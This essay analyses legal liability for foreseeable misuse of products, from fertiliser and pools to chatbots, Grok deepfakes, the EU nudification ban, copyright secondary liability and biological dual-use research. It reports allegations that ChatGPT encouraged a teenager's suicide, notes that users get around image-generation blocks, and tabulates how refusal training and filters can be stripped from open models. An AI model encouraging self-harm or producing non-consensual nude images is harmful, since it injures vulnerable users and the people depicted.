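*Port Authority v. Arcadian* shows one way courts limit manufacturers' liability for misuse. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner, the Port Authority, sued several fertiliser manufacturers, alleging that the bombers had used their products and that additives could have made the fertiliser harder to detonate. Judge Bassler dismissed the suit in 1997, and Judge Roth upheld the dismissal for the federal Third Circuit in 1999. The Third Circuit reasoned that the fertiliser was not dangerous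 in itself and became part of a weapon only after the terrorists had altered it and combined it with other materials. It also found that their crime was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves the earlier actor of legal responsibility.

The court reasonably based its decision on the need for alteration. Bomb-making failed the ease test because it required significant modification, while the cologne needed none. The court's approach to evidence is harder to defend. In *Indian Brand Farms, Inc. v. Novartis Crop Protection, Inc*, a later suit over a pesticide, a judge cited *Arcadian* for New Jersey's rule that foreseeability is objective. Under this rule, a maker's knowledge of earlier misuse is irrelevant because it shows only what that maker foresaw.

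An objective test is useful because it stops a maker from escaping liability by staying ignorant. Assessors should still consider records of past misuse, which are some of the best evidence of what people will do next. If people have repeatedly misused a product in the same way, a reasonable maker could foresee that they would do it again.

### When the seller already knows

In two groups of more recent cases, plaintiffs have relied heavily on what the company knew. Snapchat's Speed Filter displayed a user's current speed on a photo or video. In 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Parents of two of the men alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward speeds over 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew about this belief and about earlier crashes.

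Snap argued that the claim was barred by section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the parents were suing over the app's design and not over anything a user had posted. It did not decide whether the filter was defective. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a man sued after a driver, allegedly using the filter, hit his car at over 100 miles per hour and injured him. Georgia's Supreme Court held that a maker must take reasonable care in its designs against misuse it could reasonably foresee, even if that misuse is intentional.

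In Davis's terms, the filter arguably encouraged speeding, although it did not make any car go faster. It was also easy to separate from the rest of the product. After Snap removed it in 2021, people could still use Snapchat to send pictures.

The suits against Amazon concern a product it did not design. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 after buying sodium nitrite on its website. Laboratories use the chemical, and diluted forms cure meat, but the families allege that the concentrated form has no household use. They also allege that Amazon knew from 2018 that people were buying it for suicide, kept selling it without restriction, and recommended products that would help a buyer carry out a suicide. According to the families, eBay and Etsy had removed it from their sites by 2020.

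In 2024 Judge Hazelrigg of the Washington Court of Appeals ruled for Amazon because suicide was a superseding cause. The Washington Supreme Court reversed that decision on 19 February 2026 in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Whitener, 2026). Whitener wrote that Amazon has a duty of reasonable care, which the buyers' possible misuse does not eliminate. A jury must decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of selling the chemical, and Amazon can still raise misuse as a defence. The suits can therefore proceed, but no court has found Amazon liable. A federal judge dismissed a parallel suit, *McCarthy v. Amazon*, in 2023. Dechert (2024), a law firm, reported that the case was before the Ninth Circuit, which might wait for the Washington ruling.

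Amazon argued that there is no principled way to say "what frequency of misuse triggers the duty to refrain from selling a product", and that a single report might expose a retailer to liability. This argument is a form of the use-share test. Whitener answered only that such arguments could not end the case before the families had a chance to prove their claims.

Two justices who wrote separately were more specific. Justice Steven González thought it at least negligent to keep selling a dangerous product that vulnerable people are known to use in this way without taking reasonable steps to prevent it. He wrote that "Algorithms are not neutral" and compared Amazon's recommendations to putting the items together on a shop shelf. Justice Salvador Mungia limited the duties he proposed to products that have no household use, rapidly kill anyone who swallows them, and are known to the seller as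 a means of suicide. Under his approach, courts need not fix how often misuse must occur, because restricting such a product would barely affect ordinary shoppers.

### When the harm is the product

In most design cases, the plaintiff proposes a safer version of the product. If no safer version exists, a court would have to decide whether anyone should sell that type of product at all. Lawyers call this category liability.

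*O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983) is the best-known case in favour of letting juries find a whole type of product defective. Gary O'Brien dived into a shallow above-ground swimming pool, his hands slid apart on its vinyl bottom, and he hit his head. The jury put 85% of the blame on him, so he recovered nothing, but the judge had not let the jury consider whether the design was defective. New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that a jury might find that the risks of such pools outweighed their usefulness, even if nobody could make a safer bottom for them.

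In 1987 New Jersey's legislature largely reversed this rule. A manufacturer there is now generally not liable for a product's design if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed. The exception is an egregiously unsafe product that has little or no usefulness and whose risks are either unknown to ordinary users or fall on other people.

Firearms had a similar history. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), Maryland's highest court held that makers of "Saturday Night Specials", cheap and easily hidden handguns, could be liable to people shot by criminals. It reasoned that these guns were too inaccurate and unreliable for most lawful purposes but well suited to crime. The court did not extend this liability to handguns in general, because a gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger is working properly. Maryland's legislature overturned the ruling in 1988, and voters upheld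 that decision. Since 2005, a federal statute has barred most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse.

In *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997), victims of a shooting on a commuter train sued the maker of the gunman's bullets, which were designed to expand on impact and cause severe wounds. The federal Second Circuit held that the risk-utility test did not apply because the risk was the bullet's primary function. It saw no reason to look for a safer design of a product meant to kill or wound. The purpose test would count that intent against the maker, but in this case the intent helped defeat the victims' claim.

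The Third Restatement mostly follows the courts that refused to call a product defective without one of the ordinary grounds. Comment d to section 2 applies this approach to alcohol, firearms and above-ground pools. Comment e allows a possible exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, meaning those with extreme danger and negligible social value. In its illustration, an exploding cigar sets fire to a man's beard, and a jury might find the cigar defective even if no alternative would work as well for a prank.

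Comment e also discusses a toy gun that fires hard pellets. If the product is "a toy gun", then guns that fire water or soft balls are reasonable alternatives. If it is "a realistic gun that fires hard pellets", there is no alternative, because buyers value the same feature that injures children. A court that accepts the narrower description could still find the toy defective if it decides that the power to injure is unacceptable in a toy. This is the closest the doctrine comes to treating the harm as the product itself. Before the Restatement was final, *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, a law review article, argued for removing this exception, which was then in comment d.

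Courts rarely use the exception, partly because it requires a judgement they are poorly placed to make. Expert witnesses can compare a saw with a guard to one without, but to decide whether society is better off without backyard pools, a court would need to know how much pleasure owners get from them, what those owners would do instead, and how dangerous the substitutes are. A large enough verdict could also effectively ban a product without a legislative vote. The reversals in New Jersey and Maryland suggest that legislators want to make such decisions themselves.

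Supporters of category liability reply that a verdict need not work as a ban. If makers pay for the injuries, they can raise the price, and people who value the product enough will still buy it. That argument is stronger for pools, where the buyer or a guest bears most of the risk, than for undressing apps, because a higher price wouldn't give the person in the photograph any say.

### Alternative design as a separability test

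The requirement of a reasonable alternative design resembles the separability test, except that the plaintiff usually has to prove that such a design was available. CALI's second edition notes that the requirement is controversial partly because it is mandatory for the plaintiff rather than one of several ways to prove a defect. It can be hard to meet for cigarettes, because the smoke that harms smokers is also what they pay for. *New Theories of Cigarette Liability* examines whether smokers could bring a design claim under the Third Restatement.

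Since a core affordance is by definition hard to remove, a plaintiff who proves that a harm comes from one has nearly proved that no reasonable alternative design exists. A design claim against a lock pick fails for this reason. Comment e helps the plaintiff only if the product has almost no legitimate value, which is probably true of an undressing app but not of a general image model. A court can therefore find no design defect in a product whose ordinary capabilities do great harm.

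Other claims may still succeed. A maker may have failed to warn, although a warning does little for people harmed by someone else's deliberate use. A seller may also have been careless about whom it supplied. The Amazon suits take this approach because nobody can redesign sodium nitrite, but a shop can restrict who buys it. For an AI model, access controls and monitoring might be the alternative if changing the model would destroy too much of its value.

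### Chatbots and the misuse defence

A court has to decide whether an AI system is a product before it can apply these rules to it. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its conversations (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

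Other courts may treat software differently. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected product liability claims against several social media companies but let a negligence claim continue.

OpenAI explicitly raised misuse in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him, and their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for such conversations. OpenAI answered that the death resulted from Raine's misuse and that ChatGPT did not cause it (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). It also called his use unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable and improper.

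"Unforeseeable" is the most important of these words under the Third Restatement, and a use can be unauthorised and unintended but still foreseeable. If anything, a rule against discussing self-harm is evidence that the company expected some users to discuss it. The defence would be much stronger if OpenAI could show that Raine's use was unforeseeable, but that seems difficult when people consult the system about nearly everything.

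OpenAI has a better argument on causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. A jury could accept this and reduce or refuse damages. But under comment l to section 2, a warning does not replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. The parents might propose a chatbot that ends such a conversation or brings in a human, as long as it would still be useful to people who need to talk about distress.

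The misuse defence still appears to be undecided. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits over psychological harm from ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination puts similar cases before one judge without deciding whether any of the claims are sound. In April a federal judge let a separate wrongful death suit proceed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare these suits to earlier claims against Meta in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

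A suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has again raised the question of how precisely a company must foresee harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That may be true of this one user, but under the reasoning in *Moran*, the plaintiff would ask whether OpenAI could foresee that some users would seek help with violence, and then whether a reasonable design would have responded differently.

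### Grok and the person in the photograph

In the suits over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, someone other than the victim misused the product. One woman filed *Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026) in California in January on behalf of everyone whom Grok had depicted in this way without consent. Her claims include design defects, manufacturing defects and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, made similar claims in New York.

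The latest rulings in both cases concern procedure. In late September 2026, the California judge refused to pause the class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported that in July a New York judge declined to delay the transfer of St. Clair's case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene.

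xAI's owner, SpaceX, has been blaming users. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, describes suits that Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November under consumer protection law. In response, the company's safety team said that people had deliberately got around the safeguards. xAI itself had sued one such user in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The user may well deserve most of the blame, but his liability does not automatically remove the company's. It matters more how much effort the evasion took, and whether a better filter would have stopped it.

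These plaintiffs have an easier design argument than smokers do, because they can propose an image editor that refuses to undress real people and still retouches portraits. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse* (2026) reports that xAI restricted the feature on 8 January. To avoid discouraging repairs, a federal rule of evidence bars plaintiffs from using such a later fix to prove a defect, though they may use it to show that a fix was feasible if the maker disputes this. A risk assessor is not bound by this rule and can treat the change as an informal experiment in separability.

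The type of injury may be the harder problem for these plaintiffs. Product liability law developed mainly to address physical injury and property damage, whereas a fake nude mainly causes humiliation and fear. That may be one reason their complaints also include claims such as defamation and intrusion into private affairs.

### The new European directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, so it covers AI systems, but it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

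Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or children behaving in foreseeable ways. It also rules out the defence that a warning makes an otherwise defective product safe.

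Unlike the Third Restatement, the directive does not require the injured person to prove a reasonable alternative design, though a claimant might still offer one as evidence of the safety the public can expect. Article 13 allows courts to reduce compensation for the injured person's own fault, but not merely because a third party's act contributed to the damage. If a court found an image editor defective, its provider could not reduce what it owed a victim by blaming the user who typed the request.

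It is less clear whether deliberate abuse can help prove the defect. Making a fake nude of a classmate is easy to foresee, but it is also unreasonable, and the recital's examples involve carelessness and immaturity rather than malice. The misuse could count as foreseeable behaviour by a child when a 15-year-old does it, but might not count when a 40-year-old does the same thing with the same button. The directive also covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a victim who is humiliated but has no diagnosis would have to rely on a different law.

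## Laws that classify a tool by its purpose or its capability

Product liability courts usually weigh a product's dangers against its usefulness, while some other laws depend more on what kind of tool the product is. In US copyright law, a company that supplies a copying tool is responsible for its customers' infringement mainly if it intended them to infringe. The European Union's ban on AI systems that make fake nudes also covers systems whose providers did not intend that use, if users can readily get the images and the safeguards are too weak.

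### Copyright law and the supplier's intention

Copyright owners can sue people who copy their work without permission, but suing individual users does little to reduce copying online. Owners therefore often bring contributory infringement claims against the company that supplied the tool or service. The Copyright Act does not expressly provide for this kind of liability, so the Supreme Court has set its limits case by case.

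In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), copyright owners sued over the Betamax, an early video recorder. A lower court held Sony liable, partly because it considered infringement the recorder's main or most conspicuous use. In effect, it applied the use-share test. The Supreme Court reversed because people could also use the recorder lawfully on a substantial scale, for example to record a programme and watch it later. The Court needed to know only what the Betamax could do, so it did not have to measure how owners mostly used it.

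*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies that distributed file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, but the Supreme Court held that a jury could find the companies liable because they had promoted it as a tool for infringement. They had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to filter out infringing files, and relied on revenue that grew with use. The Court added that failing to prevent infringement would not by itself make a distributor liable.

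In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court limited a supplier's contributory liability for copyright infringement to two grounds. The copyright owner must show either that the supplier induced infringement through specific acts or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

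Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that had been used to infringe copyright. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in March 2026 because Cox had not encouraged infringement and internet access has many lawful uses. The majority held that knowing some customers will infringe does not amount to intending it.

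Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard under which a supplier could be liable for knowingly and materially contributing to infringement.

Inducement is close to the purpose test, since the copyright owner has to show what the supplier intended. A service tailored to infringement resembles the undressing app, which has no other use that could justify it. The ease and separability tests play almost no part. Cox could hardly have called its customers' infringement unforeseeable after 163,148 notices, and foreseeability would have mattered a great deal in a product liability case. A copyright ruling in a supplier's favour is therefore weak evidence that the harmful use is rare, difficult or surprising.

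Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She imagined a customer who asks a shop for a new internet connection because another provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him one without risking liability. She would have left room for the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can infer intent when someone knows that harm is practically certain. She gave the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody.

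Even under her approach, the maker of a general-purpose tool would rarely be liable. She cites a 2025 case in which the Court rejected Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers, although the manufacturers knew that some dealers sold their guns unlawfully. Knowing that some unidentified users will do harm is different from knowing that a particular customer will.

At least one lower court has continued to give weight to takedown notices. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), a law firm, describes a photographer's suit against Twitter, now X, which allegedly ignored more than 100 requests to take down his pictures. A California judge let the suit continue, distinguishing Twitter from Cox because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it cannot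 establish contributory liability.

### One script or the whole platform

*Nazemian v. NVIDIA* shows how much the result can depend on which part of a product a court examines. NVIDIA supplies the NeMo Megatron Framework, a software toolkit for building language models. Three authors allege that the toolkit included scripts that download and prepare The Pile, a collection of training text. According to their complaint, one part of The Pile consists of about 196,640 pirated books.

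NVIDIA (2026) argued that the court should look at the whole framework, which customers can use to train models on licensed text, recognise speech or analyse biological molecules. It said the download step was optional and off by default, and that users had to modify the script to turn it on. It also said the script would work with any dataset, and that the plaintiffs had not identified any customer who used the script to download The Pile. It warned that if the plaintiffs' theory succeeded, suppliers of cloud platforms and compilers could be liable for whatever their customers did.

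NVIDIA had earlier compared its framework to Microsoft Word, which opens documents whether or not they infringe. Nath and colleagues (2026), lawyers for the plaintiff authors, replied in *Plaintiffs’ Supplemental Brief Regarding Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* that the right comparison was a version of Word with a function for importing pirated texts. They wrote that nobody could run the scripts without copying the authors' books. They also quoted a statement that the code could download and extract 30 files of The Pile in about 70 minutes, and took this as evidence that NVIDIA wanted to make infringement faster.

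On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory infringement claim proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he agreed that the scripts were what mattered, and the authors had alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. He also accepted that distributing such code could count as inducement even without advertising.

A separate claim for vicarious infringement requires that the supplier could control the infringement and profited directly from it. Tigar dismissed this claim but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims*, 2026). They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining pirated books.

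Tigar had to assume the allegations were true, so he has not decided what the scripts do or why NVIDIA wrote them. The parties were still disputing the evidence in October, according to PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (2026). The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that the hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is set for August 2027.

The two sides mostly disagree about what to examine and how to describe it.

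| What the court examines | Lawful uses | Likely result under *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| The whole framework | Many | Protected unless NVIDIA induced infringement |
| The scripts, as the authors describe them | None | Tailored to infringement |
| The scripts, as NVIDIA describes them | Preparing any dataset the user chooses | Protected unless NVIDIA induced infringement |

The same code can therefore receive opposite labels. Judging a smaller unit, such as the scripts, does not determine the label either, because the scripts can be described as copying pirated books or as copying text files in general. The Pile also contains other material, which someone might have a lawful reason to want. The paper responds that the scripts, as written, copy the books anyway.

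The separability test is a reasonable way to choose the unit. If NVIDIA could delete the scripts and leave the rest of the framework working, it makes sense to judge the scripts separately. A supplier should not be able to protect a harmful component by bundling it with useful ones. The test would not have helped the copyright owners in *Sony*, even if they had sued over the Betamax's record button alone, because that button served both viewers who wanted to watch a programme later and pirates who wanted to sell copies.

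Unlike a harmful add-on, a core affordance has no separate harmful part that can be removed. A photo editor's "remove clothing" button is easy to judge and delete by itself, but the editor's general ability to redraw part of a photograph as the user asks has no separate component for undressing people. An assessor who judges only the editor as a whole may overlook the button, while one who looks only for harmful components may conclude that an editor without the button is safe.

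### When a general purpose includes high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act also relies heavily on intention. A system's intended purpose, as stated in the provider's documents, helps determine whether it counts as high-risk and must meet strict requirements. This is difficult to apply to a general assistant, because the provider may say only that it helps with all kinds of work and never mention a high-risk use such as sorting job applications.

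The European Commission's guidance, quoted by Smith (2026) in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, addresses this gap. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the system counts as high-risk. Smith quoted the passage in May 2026, and the final guidance may differ.

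The guidance gives one answer to Boine and Rolnick's observation that a general-purpose model has no intended purpose. Under the guidance, a general purpose includes the high-risk uses that the provider has not ruled out. Providers must exclude these uses "consistently", which makes it harder for them to rely on small print. For example, a provider has not consistently excluded hiring if its terms forbid that use but its sales page shows a manager ranking applicants.

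As with misuse, a provider can still change the classification by rewriting its documents, so two assistants that rank job applicants equally well may be classified differently. The classification has limited practical effect for now because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

### The EU ban on fake nudes, element by element

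Rewriting the documents helps much less under the ban on fake nudes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added this ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The ban came after people made many sexualised images with Grok in early 2026 and has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

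The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Article 5(1a) specifies when a provider may not put such a system on the market or into service.

One ground in the new article is intended purpose, which an undressing app plainly meets. If this were the only ground, a provider of a general image editor could escape the article by advertising the editor for portraits. The alternative ground has several elements, all required.

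- **The system makes the outcome foreseeable.** The article refers to a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities". An authority can therefore rely on the training data or the editing tools, and does not need an internal message showing that somebody wanted the harm. It also does not have to show that the provider could have predicted what one particular user would do.
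- **The outcome is reproducible.** A single strange image after thousands of ordinary requests should not be enough. The article gives no minimum success rate, so it is unclear how to treat an editor that produces a fake nude in, say, one attempt out of 20.
- **The user needs no "significant technical modification".** Rewording a request is surely not such a modification, and retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs probably is. A harder case is a user who, with a few clicks, loads an add-on that a stranger has already trained. The model has changed significantly, but the user has done almost no work.
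- **The safeguards fall short.** The system lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent the outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The provider must take reasonably foreseeable misuse into account when choosing these measures.

Foreseeability, reproducibility and the lack of significant modification together make up the ease test. The safeguards element is a form of the separability test, because the provider has to block the harmful use but can keep the others. Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capabilities of image systems. The EU therefore allows the capability itself but bans putting it on the market without adequate protection.

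This approach assumes that adequate protection is possible. Applied strictly, the article would keep a useful editor off the market if nobody could reliably block fake nudes. The word "reasonable" gives authorities some room to avoid that result, but it may also let them accept a system that still does considerable harm.

The ban applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, only when they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A photographer who retouches portraits with a poorly safeguarded editor does not break this rule, even if the editor produces a nude image by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would be held responsible under other laws, such as criminal law. The AI Act addresses such cases mainly through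 its rules for providers.

The ban exempts uses that people value, such as cartoons, virtual clothes fitting that leaves intimate parts covered, and medical images made with the patient's consent. An online service, unlike a lock pick, can at least ask for proof of consent, and Recital 12 also states that a system intended for making intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

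### What counts as adequate

Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Installing the best available filter is therefore not enough if the filter barely works.

Neither the article nor the recital specifies how effective a safeguard must be. Suppose that users of an editor make a million attempts to undress someone and a filter blocks 99% of them. The filter has greatly reduced the likelihood that any one attempt will succeed, but users still get 10,000 fake nudes. An authority could find that reduction sufficient, or it could conclude that the system fails the article's requirement to "reliably prevent" the outcome. A provider can't be sure in advance which view the authority will take.

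Supporters can reply that a fixed figure would soon be outdated and that providers would aim for exactly that number. A percentage would also depend on which attempts the testers chose, since blunt requests are easier to block than disguised ones. Recital 14 presents the ban as closely tailored because providers of systems that are not intended for such material need to take only reasonable and adequate measures. These are good reasons to avoid a single number in the law, but regulators could still publish test methods and examples of passing and failing systems.

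The uncertainty matters more if different authorities enforce the rule. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that each member state has its own market surveillance authority, such as the Bundesnetzagentur in Germany. However, under the regulation's recitals, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over some systems, including those from a company that also built the underlying general-purpose model, which appears to include Grok. National authorities would usually still oversee smaller apps built on other companies' models.

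### Circumvention and open models

Providers may also object that they will be blamed when users deliberately defeat their safeguards. Köver reports that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of people, but that users can get around these blocks. Recital 12 requires providers to plan for circumvention only if it is reasonably foreseeable and needs no significant technical modification. When people observe or report other circumvention, providers must take reasonable corrective measures.

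This division seems fair for a service that the provider runs. If users get around a filter by describing nudity in medical terms, the provider can see the requests and change the filter that week. The division is much harder to apply to open models, which people can download, run on their own computers and alter. Most of the safeguards the recital suggests are weaker once a model has been released this way.

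| Safeguard | What remains once users run their own copy |
|---|---|
| Removing sexual images from the training data | It lasts until somebody trains the model further |
| Training the model to refuse requests | It lasts until somebody trains the refusals away |
| Filters on requests and finished images | Users who control the software can remove them |
| Usage restrictions | The licence still forbids the use, but the provider can't close an account |
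| Abuse detection and action on reports | The provider can't see the use and can correct only later versions |

AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decision-making, has warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. As Köver summarises its argument, such liability would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

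Köver replies that the new rules take this into account. If someone deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, the result counts as a new system for which that person is responsible. Under Recital 12, corrective measures must also be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, for example as an open-source release.

The reply answers the worry about unlimited liability, but it does little for victims if the person who removed the safeguards is anonymous or outside the EU. It also leaves the developer's own duties unclear if a filter can be removed by changing one line of code, because an authority would have to decide whether that change is a significant technical modification. If it is not, the original developer would have to prevent the harm by means that survive the change, such as cleaning the training data. If it is, the developer could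 comply by adding a filter that almost any interested user can remove.

It seems better to judge the change by how easily ordinary users can make it than by how many lines of code it involves. Recital 12 supports this reading because it refers to foreseeable circumvention, but no published court ruling on the new article has tested it yet.

### Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge

Minnesota banned nudification technology on websites and apps in May 2026. Fortune (2026) called the law the first of its kind in the United States. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI sued on 27 July, a few days before the law took effect.

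xAI's main objection concerns the kind of safeguards clause that the EU included. Mealey's, in *X.AI Sues, Seeks To Block Minnesota ‘Nudification’ Law* (2026), reports the company's claim that platforms would be liable even if they took good-faith, state-of-the-art steps to prevent nudification. If xAI reads the law correctly, a provider's efforts would not protect it when a determined user succeeds. Under the EU rule, a provider of a general system with adequate safeguards does not break the ban merely because one user gets through.

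The company also argues that the law restricts speech too broadly and violates the First Amendment. According to TechSpot, it said the law could cover pictures of shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear. The EU ban avoids much of this overbreadth because it lists the body parts it covers and excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal them. The company also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images would owe $50 billion, or $500,000 per image.

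The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered that xAI had challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it. The office argued that xAI could win such a challenge only by showing that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones, and that xAI had effectively conceded that many applications were constitutional. On this argument, even if the law mistakenly covers a few swimwear pictures, a court could protect them without striking down the ban on fake nudes.

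Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law in July and again on 4 September. CBS News reports that he cited the public interest, xAI's delay in suing, and its failure to show a threat of irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional. xAI then gave notice of an appeal to the federal Eighth Circuit, according to MPR News (2026). CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that a federal appeals court put the law on hold, apparently in response to that appeal. Such a pause would not settle the constitutional question either.

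*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI altered Grok in Minnesota after the law took effect, and that Frank considered those changes in his September ruling. The company could evidently restrict its product in one state while still offering it elsewhere. Those restrictions would be evidence of separability if Minnesotans could still retouch portraits and make other lawful pictures, but not if xAI had to withdraw most image editing to comply.

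## Dual-use research: judging the experiment, not the aim

The purpose test helps little in the life sciences, because scientists who make a microbe more dangerous are usually trying to prevent disease or control a pest. US policy defines dual-use research as research with legitimate purposes. Governments needed another way to identify risky projects, and over about 25 years they settled on judging what an experiment's results would enable someone to do.

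### A result the researchers did not want

In 2001 Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations published a study of mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. After they added a gene to the virus, it killed every vaccinated mouse and 60% of the mice with genetic resistance, according to *Dual-use decision making*. They had not sought this result, but it suggested that someone might alter a human poxvirus so that vaccination no longer protected people.

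The Australian government decided that publishing was safer than withholding the results. Its main reason, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, was that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without thinking about what could result. This is a good argument about accidents but a weaker one about malice, because a paper that warns careful scientists also informs anyone who wants to produce the effect.

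Later that year somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The attacks had nothing to do with mousepox, but they made policymakers much more interested in what biologists were publishing.

### Seven classes of experiment

In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after committee chairman Gerald Fink. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, credit the report with the phrase "dual use dilemma".

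The report named seven classes of experiment that deserved review: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it cause worse disease, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help turn it into a weapon.

None of the seven classes refers to the scientist's motives. The mousepox study belongs in the vaccine class whether the researchers wanted to control mice or harm people. Because the classes predate any particular proposal, they also make it harder for an assessor to choose the description after seeing the harm.

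According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the Fink report recommended that existing biosafety committees do the reviewing and stressed that science should remain open.

### When the dangerous property was the goal

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed many of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers describing versions of the virus that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

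The mousepox researchers found a dangerous property by accident, while the flu researchers set out to produce one. The flu researchers still had a protective aim, which was to help health officials learn whether bird flu could adapt to mammals and what to look for if it did.

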